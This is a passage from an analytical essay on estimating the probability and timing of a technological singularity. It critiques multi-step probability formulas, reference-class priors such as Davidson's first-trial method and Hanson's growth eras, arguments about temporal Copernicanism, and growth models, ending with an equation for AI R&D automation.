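Nielsen first answered that adding the step makes no difference, because the probabilities of the two smaller steps must multiply to the probability of the step they replace. That is true for any one person whose probabilities are consistent, but the commenter was objecting to the ranges, which do change.

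His later answer is much better. He supposed that people can build human-level AI, but that four more things must happen before a machine runs freely, each with a probability of 0.5. The product is 1/16, so the sceptic must believe there is an almost 94 percent chance that people who had such machines would keep them locked up. Hardly any important technology has stayed locked up for long. Each probability looked moderate, but together they imply something few people would defend.

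The same test raises a problem for Nielsen's own floor. His lowest values for B and C multiply to 0.02, so his extreme sceptic is 98 percent sure that human-level AI would not lead to a singularity. If he had treated everything after A as one step and given it his usual minimum of 0.1, the floor would have been 1 percent, five times higher. Being humble about each step doesn't determine how many steps to use. The 0.2 percent floor therefore follows from one reasonable-looking set of assumptions, and a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a minimum that everyone must accept.

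### The multiple-stage fallacy

A related mistake, which Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, is to list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a middling probability, and multiply them into a tiny number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to about 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75 percent.

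The low forecast in August may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer error was in the estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and the forecaster has to imagine having learned this before estimating the fifth stage. This is hard to do fully, even for someone who knows the rule. Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, also turned out to be unnecessary because Trump had enough delegates without one.

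Both problems affect Nielsen's formula. Another commenter raised the route that Sandberg described, in which copies of a human-level program are enough to transform the world. Nielsen agreed that a world without an explosion (B) would still be remarkable, but his formula omits this route. His moderate low values give the singularity a probability of 1.2 percent. If human-level AI without an explosion also has a 10 percent chance of transforming the world, this route adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 1.6 percentage points, which more than doubles the total.

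Arbital adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to the fallacy, because they hesitate to give any stage a 90 percent probability even when the evidence supports it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people tend to be underconfident about quite easy questions, so lowering every high probability by the same amount would make some estimates worse.

Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the method. He had singled out the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that a person frozen after death would one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and saw no other promising route. He added that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase, and do much better by estimating each step than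 by guessing the total. But businesses can count the people who drop out at each step, which nobody can do for a singularity. Kaufman also argued that splitting up a large question forces a forecaster to think through what has to happen, and this reason applies more easily to a singularity.

### A probability with nine decimal places

Forecasters can raise an estimate just as easily. One who gives each of ten independent routes to a singularity a 10 percent chance gets a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Even without listing routes, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, arrived at a "mean probability of the Singularity" of 0.834496158, which they offered as an objective measure to replace opinion.

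They chose nine abilities that a general AI should have, including learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems, and gave most of them a starting probability of 50 percent. They then used Bayes' rule to raise these probabilities based on seven achievements, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess and AlphaGo's at Go. Learning, for example, rose to 99.9 percent. But they had assigned the probabilities that went into the rule themselves. They had no evidence for two of the abilities, which stayed at 50 percent, and a third reached only 60 percent.

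Finally, they took the average of the nine, but the evidence doesn't support even the first of its nine decimal places. If a general AI needs all nine abilities, the chance of getting them all can't be higher than the chance of getting the least likely one, which is 50 percent. If the abilities are also independent, the chance of getting them all is the product of the nine figures, about 14 percent. Even a correct calculation would cover only the arrival of general AI at some unspecified date, which is at most Nielsen's event A.

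### Why the spread matters

A forecaster who is unsure of her factors can calculate with several possible values for each instead of choosing one. Suppose she thinks each of Nielsen's three factors is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on facts she doesn't know. If those facts are unrelated from one factor to the next, there are 27 equally likely combinations, with products from 0.1 percent to 73 percent. The mean is 12.5 percent, the same as she would get by multiplying the three averages, but the median is only 4.5 percent. The probability is below the mean in 19 of the 27 combinations, because a few high products pull the mean up.

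She should use the mean when betting, even though the true chance is probably lower.

Now suppose that a single unknown fact, such as how hard intelligence is to engineer, determines all three factors, so that they are all 0.1, all 0.5 or all 0.9. Each still averages 0.5, but the mean probability of a singularity rises to 28.5 percent, and multiplying the averages gives less than half the right answer. This is the same conditioning error as before. If A happens, intelligence is probably easy to engineer, so she should then give B a probability of 0.71. If B also happens, she should give C 0.80.

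In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates applied this kind of analysis to a different event, the permanent disempowerment of humanity by an out-of-control AI, given that someone builds human-level AI. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7 percent. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each picking one person's answer at random for every step. About half the results were below 3 percent, and roughly 5 percent of them were 50 percent or more. His headline estimate was 1.6 percent.

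Most of this apparent tenfold fall in the risk comes from a change in the kind of average. The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean, which a few very low results can pull down sharply. (In the example with 27 combinations, the geometric mean is 4.5 percent, the same as the median.) The ordinary mean of his simulations was perhaps 15 percent, and that is the relevant figure for deciding whether a precaution is worth its price. Bates has a stronger case when he argues that funders should try to find out whether they live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, since a single figure of 15 percent hides the difference.

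*'Dissolving' AI Risk* also concedes that the method fails if the steps are correlated. A simulation can combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next, losing any connection between each person's own answers. When Bates asked the same people for the overall risk directly, their answers averaged 23.2 percent, somewhat above the product of the steps. With only 42 respondents this is weak evidence, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if people condition too little on the earlier steps.

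### What progress to 2026 changes

The case for a low p(A) has become weaker since 2011. Nielsen allowed that intelligence might depend on some unknown physical effect that would be extraordinarily hard to engineer, and mentioned Roger Penrose's speculation that quantum gravity might be involved. Since then, machines running on ordinary digital chips have learned to write working programs and hold long conversations, which is more likely if intelligence doesn't require such an effect. If a sceptic starts with a p(A) of 0.2 and thinks this progress was four times as probable if human-level AI is coming by Nielsen's deadline as if it isn't, she should raise her p(A) to 0.5 by Bayes' rule.

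The same progress is weaker evidence about B, because people did most of the improving. It also doesn't answer Walsh's objection that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that a machine superior to people at everything would also be superior at AI research. But he says this objection is probably Walsh's strongest, since nobody knows whether intelligence can keep improving.

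Yampolskiy also answers the argument from diminishing returns, noting that the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit even though its terms keep shrinking. But the series takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. If each term were the progress from one year of research, improvement would continue forever without anything like an explosion. Learning about B requires measuring whether AI is shortening the time between advances in AI.

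Evidence about C is scarcer still. Nielsen had met sceptics who thought that self-improving machines would take no interest in people, and others who thought that faster theoretical discovery would change little because civilisation's main bottlenecks lie elsewhere. Better programs and conversations don't settle either question. They may raise B and C a little, if whatever made A easier also makes the later steps easier. But if human-level AI became certain tomorrow and B and C stayed at Nielsen's moderate values, the probability of a singularity would still be between 6 and 64 percent.

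## Which past events, if any, is it like?

A forecaster who splits the singularity into steps still has to judge how each step would go, and she has very little evidence about the later ones. She could instead ask how often events of the same general kind have happened. Car insurers do this when they set prices from the accident records of similar drivers rather than trying to predict any particular crash. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a *reference class*, and the difficulty with the singularity is deciding which events belong in it.

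### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that everything belongs to many classes. The estimated chance that a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die this year depends on whether you count him among smokers or among runners, and perhaps nobody has figures for marathon-running smokers. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help here, because the narrowest class, past singularities driven by machines, is empty, and every wider class includes events that differ from a singularity in ways that could matter.

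People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief face the same difficulty, because consistency alone doesn't determine what those degrees should be. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that if they add rules for choosing among beliefs, they have to decide which past cases count.

Even so, people who ignore past cases often forecast badly. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. He asked everyone how long the rest of the work would take, and they said between a year and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked the team's expert on curricula, who had given a similar answer, how other such teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later. He calls a forecast based on the details of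 the case the *inside view*, and one based on how similar cases turned out the *outside view*.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, recommends the outside view even for events that look unique. His example is "Grexit", the prospect in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left before, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, countries that had withdrawn from international agreements, or forced changes of currency.

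Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote this example and accept that there is never a single correct class. An insurer can still use an estimate that might change by 20 percent with the choice of data. But they think human extinction caused by AI is too far from anything in the record for the method to work. In their view, a forecaster can't learn from animal extinctions or deadly accidents whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This argument is weaker when applied to the singularity, because people have often built technologies that earlier generations attempted, and the world economy has sped up before.

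The most common complaint about the outside view is that people pick the reference class that supports their position. Enthusiasts compare AI with farming and the steam engine, and sceptics compare it with flying cars and doomsday sects. People who argue about AI online call this "reference class tennis". The choice of class can determine the answer even when everyone uses the same data. For example, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the very long record, in which growth accelerates, or on recent decades, in which it doesn't. Forecasters can at least try several classes and check which fit what has already happened.

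### Seventy years of trying

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956 and haven't succeeded. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked what this fact alone should make a person believe. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and whether it had succeeded. Success means building programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

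Davidson starts with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n years of failure, the rule gives AI researchers a 1/(n+2) chance of succeeding in the next year. At the end of 2020, when n was 64, the chance was 1/66 for the following year and about 20 percent for the period to 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956 the researchers had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Those starting estimates are much too high, given how long ambitious research usually takes.

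So Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a *first-trial probability*, 1/X, and chooses X by looking at other projects. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/(X+n) after n failures. The chance that the next k years all fail is then

(X+n−1)/(X+n) × (X+n)/(X+n+1) × … × (X+n+k−2)/(X+n+k−1)

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving (X+n−1)/(X+n+k−1). The chance of success within the next k years is therefore

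k/(X+n+k−1)

If X is 300 and 2026 ends as the seventieth year without success, the chance of human-level AI within the following ten years is 10/379, or 2.6 percent. Other values of X give very different answers.

| First-trial probability | Chance by the end of 2036 | Chance by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 6% |
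| 1/3,000 | 0.3% | 2% |

Under this formula, decades of failure are weak evidence that human-level AI is very far off, though people often argue otherwise. With X at 300, seventy failures reduce the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. A very low estimate has to come mostly from choosing a large X. The cumulative chance of success reaches 50 percent after X−1 years, so a sceptic who gives human-level AI less than a 1 percent chance by 2036 has to think it was reasonable in 1956 to expect the work to take about a thousand years.

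Davidson estimated X from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
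| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, and his cautious estimate allows for the failures the list omits. The second is mainly a check against absurd results. The reasoning would be suspect if it implied that several of ten ambitious technologies would arrive every decade. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem has little in common with building human-level AI. Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

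He chose an X between 100 and 1,000, with a central value of 300, which gave a 4 percent chance by 2036 as of the end of 2020. The chance rises to 8 percent if the unit of effort is a researcher's year of work, and to 15 percent if it is an increase in computing power. Both were growing quickly, so the coming years would include an unusually large share of all the attempts ever made. After weighting these versions and allowing for the possibility that human-level AI can't be built, he estimated an 8 percent chance by 2036 (range 1 to 18) and a 20 percent chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35).

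The method leaves out how close researchers are to their goal and how fast they are approaching it. Between 2020 and 2026, AI systems became able to write substantial working programs, but the formula counts those years as six more failures and lowers the next year's chance from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson acknowledges that some people will consider the missing evidence the most important. In 2021 he thought that leaving it out made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near human level, but it may now make them too low. The figures also cover only human-level AI, not an intelligence explosion.

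### Sudden jumps in technology

A forecaster might also ask how often progress has jumped far ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building height to the strength of chess programs. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year until it reached 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point plainly broke from it.

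*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the trends. The events include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

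On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump. At that rate, any particular measure of AI would have a 7 percent chance of one between now and 2100. AI Impacts also gives a rate of about 0.02 percent per year across all years of all its trends, which would lower the chance to 1.5 percent, but this rate depends heavily on thousands of ancient years with poor records. Even the lower rate could be too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and the error rates of image recognition programs around 2012, had no jump of more than ten years.

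A large jump in one measure can happen without anything resembling a singularity. After the first pyramid, Egyptian builders more than doubled the record height in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

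Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are a better comparison. The highest temperature at which one worked had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. An intelligence explosion would also speed up progress lastingly, but by far more and in many fields at once. Grace notes that a jump is often only the start of a more basic event, a change in the growth rate. So the frequency of jumps is at best indirect evidence about a singularity.

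The cases are more useful for showing how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the transatlantic record jumped in one day after sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplanes. AI could produce a similar jump if it gets steadily better at research for years but greatly speeds up the work only once it no longer has to wait for people. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that no jump is coming.

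### Foraging, farming and industry

The closest matches for a singularity in the economic sense are two earlier jumps in growth, the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) found that three successive eras, each with its own steady growth rate, fit 54 estimates of world output over two million years well. His later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, counts how often the economy doubled in each era: about nine times under foraging, seven under farming and, by 2008, ten under industry. Hanson writes that if eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the next change is already overdue. If he compares the industrial era instead with animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, the change is due around 2075.

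His count of two changes in 26 doublings averages one every 13 doublings. If the economy keeps doubling every 15 years, it will double about five more times by 2100, which gives a rough chance of one in three that a new era begins by then. If we count years instead, two changes in two million years gives a chance of 0.007 percent. The two estimates use the same events but differ by a factor of more than four thousand.

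The historical record favours counting by doublings over counting by years. If every year were equally likely to bring a change of era, the chance that both changes would fall within the last 10,000 of two million years would be 1 in 40,000. Counting by doublings makes the timing far less surprising, because a large share of all the doublings happened in those 10,000 years.

Even then, with only two events from which to estimate the rate, a standard 95 percent interval would put the chance of a new era by 2100 anywhere from about 5 to 75 percent. This interval also assumes that Hanson has identified the eras correctly, and he says they become more speculative the further back one looks. For most of the two million years, economists have no records of output, so they infer it from uncertain estimates of population. One commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*,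 who has modelled such data, calls them so bad that we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from verbal argument.

Hanson's 1998 paper gives dates for the next change that include 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2072 and 2162, depending on how he fits the data and which past era he takes as a guide. He also tested his models using only data up to 1900. His preferred model got the growth rate of the industrial era almost exactly right, but dated that era's takeover of the economy to about 2060, compared with 2020 when he used the full data. He concludes that timing is less reliable than growth rates.

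In the text of that version, Hanson writes that it is "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change is likely within a century. In another abstract of the paper, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era in that time. This more modest claim fits the evidence better.

The pattern also doesn't show that machines would cause the change. Hanson argues for that separately, saying that human time is the economy's main shortage. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so he argues that only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour could speed up the whole economy. A forecaster can accept Hanson's history without accepting this argument, which is an inside view.

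### What failed prophecies show

Many sceptics would instead class the singularity with the great predicted transformations that never came. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Good's ultraintelligent machine didn't arrive in the twentieth century either. If a sceptic collected 200 such prophecies, all false, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5 percent.

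One flaw in this calculation is that he collected only failures, which guaranteed a success rate of zero. A fair list would include prophecies that came true, such as the atomic bombs in a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. He should also count confident denials. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

The other flaw is treating false prophecies as evidence against a transformation. Suppose that in every generation some people announce a transformation, whether or not one is coming. The sceptic is right that, by Bayes' rule, hearing such an announcement shouldn't raise a forecaster's credence, but it shouldn't lower it either.

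A failed forecast counts for more when people today reason the same way as those who made it. Some early AI researchers expected human-level AI soon because their first programs had done well on narrow problems, so anyone who argues like that now should be less confident. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, relies on a review of past forecasts to reject the idea that technologists have repeatedly promised human-level AI in waves. The review found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for specialised tasks. In any case, Davidson's formula already accounts for the early optimists' failure, because their years are among the seventy it counts as failures, so lowering the result again because of them would count the same evidence twice.

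Karnofsky also considers the many people in history who have claimed that their cause was hugely important, most of whom must have been wrong. He replies that what matters is whether this cause has better arguments or more trustworthy supporters, and that anyone who has read that far into his series is in a good position to judge. This is not very reassuring, because people who read deeply into any cause are mostly those who found it plausible to begin with.

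### Would it be suspicious to live in the exceptional century?

Some people distrust any forecast that a singularity is near, because a singularity would make their own time special. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the writer Freddie deBoer takes the idea from cosmology that humans don't observe the universe from a privileged position and applies it to history. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and he conservatively allows them another 50,000, so a life of 100 years covers 0.033 percent of the total (he writes .33, misplacing the decimal point). He thinks it a very bad bet that those 100 years include the most important period of all, especially since people have an obvious motive to exaggerate the importance of their own time. He accepts that a special time is possible but demands extraordinary evidence for it.

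Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that years are the wrong unit. Years suit events like asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century. To estimate the chance that history's greatest playwright is alive today, he would instead count people, about 7 percent of whom are alive now out of everyone ever born. For inventions, he thinks the right measure is technological progress. World output has tripled during deBoer's life, which on a logarithmic scale is about 20 percent of all growth so far, and a similar estimate from productivity gives 15 percent. Alexander uses 15 percent as the chance that the greatest advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. He then doubles it, because Hanson counts two changes of the size in question, and gets a prior of about 30 percent for a singularity in one lifetime.

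Davidson faced the same question about units. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC and every year counts equally, an X of 300 gives human-level AI a 0.2 percent chance between 2020 and 2036. If each year counts in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress, the chance is about 3 percent, close to the 4 percent he gets by starting in 1956. Weighting every year equally is hard to defend because far more people are now doing far more research.

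But Alexander's 7 percent leaves out the future, which deBoer included. If the population stays at 8 billion for the next 50,000 years and people live 75 years on average, another 5.3 trillion people will be born, compared with about 115 billion so far. The table shows the results.

| How the chance is spread | Share that falls to the present |
|---|---|
| Evenly over 300,000 years, past and future | 0.03% |
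| Evenly over everyone born so far | 7% |
| Evenly over everyone born so far or in the next 50,000 years | 0.15% |
| In proportion to technological progress so far | 15% |

Including the future removes most of the difference between counting years and counting people. So deBoer's argument remains fairly strong despite Alexander's reply, as an argument about the *most important* period in all of human history. Only one period can be the most important, and the longer humanity lasts, the more other periods there are that could be it.

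DeBoer's prior doesn't show that a singularity is unlikely, because it is about how our period ranks against all others, and a forecast of a singularity by 2100 doesn't depend on that ranking. Similarly, if humanity survives for another million years, the largest volcanic eruption in human history is less likely to happen this century, but the chance of an eruption this century stays the same. Alexander's 30 percent also has a weakness, because it assumes that the next lifetime will contain as large a share of progress as deBoer's did. As a check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago.

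The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, argues against another claim about rank, that we live at the most influential time ever. He reports that many people he knows who care most about the very long-run future would give this claim a credence above 30 percent, but he finds it very unlikely. As Mogensen explains in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, one of MacAskill's arguments is that we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers, hardly any of whom live at the most influential time. His other, inductive argument is that opportunities to do good have improved as knowledge has grown, so people in the future will probably have better ones than we do.

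MacAskill uses "influential" to mean how much good someone can do by spending resources directly instead of investing them. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives the example of a dollar that grows by 5 percent a year to about $17,000 after 200 years. His arguments are therefore about whether to spend now or save, and they can be right even if a singularity is coming. For example, if one arrives in 2070 and people in 2060 can do far more about it than people today, then today isn't the most influential time. His arguments also don't provide a number to start from. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a forum reply to his later article, expresses regret that he doesn't give figures for his credence before or after considering the evidence.

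Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15 to 30 percent, and asks how much evidence he needs to justify that. If humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human, and will last as long again, a century picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

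He thinks the last figure is far too low because people alive now would then be among the very first of all humans, when civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. If there is a 10 percent chance that people will launch a civilisation across the galaxy within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it happens.

To get from there to 15 percent, Karnofsky needs evidence that is about 176 times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. People often encounter even stronger evidence. Alexander points out that a baby has only a 0.05 percent chance of being born in Los Angeles, but that anyone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should discard that estimate. Nothing known about AI is as clear as the Hollywood sign, but the example shows that a tiny prior is no reason to stop looking at evidence.

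### How wide the starting range is

A forecaster who doesn't know which way of counting is right can average the answers, weighted by how much she trusts each. Suppose she gives 90 percent of the weight to counting changes of growth by years, which yields a probability of 0.007 percent by 2100, and 10 percent to counting them by doublings, which yields about 33 percent. Her average is 3.3 percent. It would stay near the low figure only if she were almost sure that counting by years is right, and that method makes the dates of farming and industry a 1 in 40,000 coincidence.

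The reference classes also limit how high her estimate can go. Davidson's preferred values of X give human-level AI a 6 to 30 percent chance by 2100. With Nielsen's moderate range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the next step, the chance that human-level AI arrives by then and leads to an intelligence explosion is between about 1 and 24 percent. This range is wide, but it excludes many confident claims about the singularity. To get from 5 percent to 90 percent, she needs evidence that is 171 times as probable if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. Getting from 5 percent down to one in a million takes evidence more than 50,000 times as probable if it isn't coming. Seventy years without human-level AI are far too weak as evidence for that, because even with X at 300 there was an 81 percent chance that it wouldn't arrive in that time.

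## What do mathematical models of growth say?

Counting past events uses very little of the historical record, because two jumps in growth over two million years give a forecaster only two data points. A forecaster can instead fit an equation for the size of the population or the economy to every estimate from that period. Such an equation can also give a date, and the most famous one gave an exact day.

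### World population and Friday the 13th

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a short paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people, t is the date in years, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026 as a decimal. Because the exponent is almost 1, the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left until that date, when N becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) notes that the date is now a month away and the world population is still finite.

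| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

The curve was based on the idea that people improve technology and better technology supports more people. For most of history that was about right. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population, which produces hyperbolic growth. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1 percent by 2020. For the population to grow by 14 percent that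 year instead, roughly three in five women of childbearing age would have had to have a baby.

This slowdown did not show in the population totals for a long time. In 1990, the formula's estimate was still slightly below the actual population, although the growth rate had been falling for more than twenty years. The growth rate is therefore a much better early check on a hyperbola than the total.

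Population growth stopped following the hyperbola because parents could choose not to have more children as they grew richer. The corresponding step in AI research is turning better software into more researchers. A company can do that by running more copies of a program, so if hyperbolic growth in AI fails, it will probably fail at a different step.

### Infinite output in 2047

Von Foerster's curve is deterministic. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, adds random shocks that push world output up or down. In this model a larger economy grows faster, so a shock that raises output in one century also raises growth in later ones. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of output since 10,000 BC, and the median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047.

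Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable, and didn't expect it to happen. There is also little reason to trust the predicted date, because most of the acceleration in the data comes from centuries for which nobody recorded output. Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to rise as the economy gets larger, but since about 1970 the world economy has become several times larger while its growth rate has drifted down. Hanson's growth modes fit much the same history with a few eras of steady growth rates, which don't imply a date when output becomes infinite.

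In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used more recent and more reliable figures to examine whether rapid progress in computing could make the whole economy accelerate. His answer depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. Suppose a firm needs both calculations and deliveries. If cheap computers can take over the work of delivery drivers, the firm buys more and more computing, and its output rises with the supply of chips. If they can't, calculations become almost free, deliveries make up nearly all of the firm's costs, and the number of drivers limits output.

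Nordhaus derived tests from this. In an economy approaching a singularity, for example, productivity growth should be rising, and a growing share of income should go to owners of capital instead of workers. Most of his tests came out negative. A few trends were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that they would take around a century to reach the required level. These results are decent evidence that no economic singularity was under way when he wrote, but weaker evidence about the next twenty years, because national statistics might not show an intelligence explosion until long after it had started.

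### The equation for AI that improves AI

Recent models leave out births and national income and describe the feedback loop within AI research. The most prominent comes from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the official summary published by the policy research organisation GovAI, points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel.

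Li and colleagues set out the equation, which comes from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which one can think of as the amount of useful work it does on a given set of chips. E is the research effort that goes into improving it. The two exponents are easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

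The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, since doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, since doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this in gives

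dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

and c is a constant. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the easy ideas have gone. If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up. Economists usually express this as the *returns parameter*, r = λ/β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

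When ε is positive, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Separating the variables and integrating gives

T = 1/(ε × g)

where T is the time left and g is the growth rate at the start. Halving ε doubles the wait, and so does halving the initial growth rate.

Researchers can estimate r from history without knowing λ and β separately. If effort and software have both grown at steady rates, then E^λ / A^β must have stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. r is therefore the number of times software doubled for each doubling of research effort.

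### Seventeen months

The Chan paper's central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give ε = 0.39 and r = 1.386. Such estimates come from studies of particular parts of AI. Dong (2026), in a Chinese report for Wallstreetcn on Hinton's first paper about self-improving AI, gives central estimates of r from three subfields, ranging from about 1.2 to 1.9.

With an ε of 0.39, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

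| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time since full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.1 months |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16.1 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17.3 months |

After nine doublings the software is 512 times as good as at the start and is improving about eleven times as fast. The claim Dong reports, that a year of today's progress could eventually take about five weeks, comes from this speedup. If the doublings continued forever, the remaining ones would take another 1.7 months in all, for a total of 19 months. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity at the end as the point where their model breaks down. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* reports that they also call their evidence preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect.

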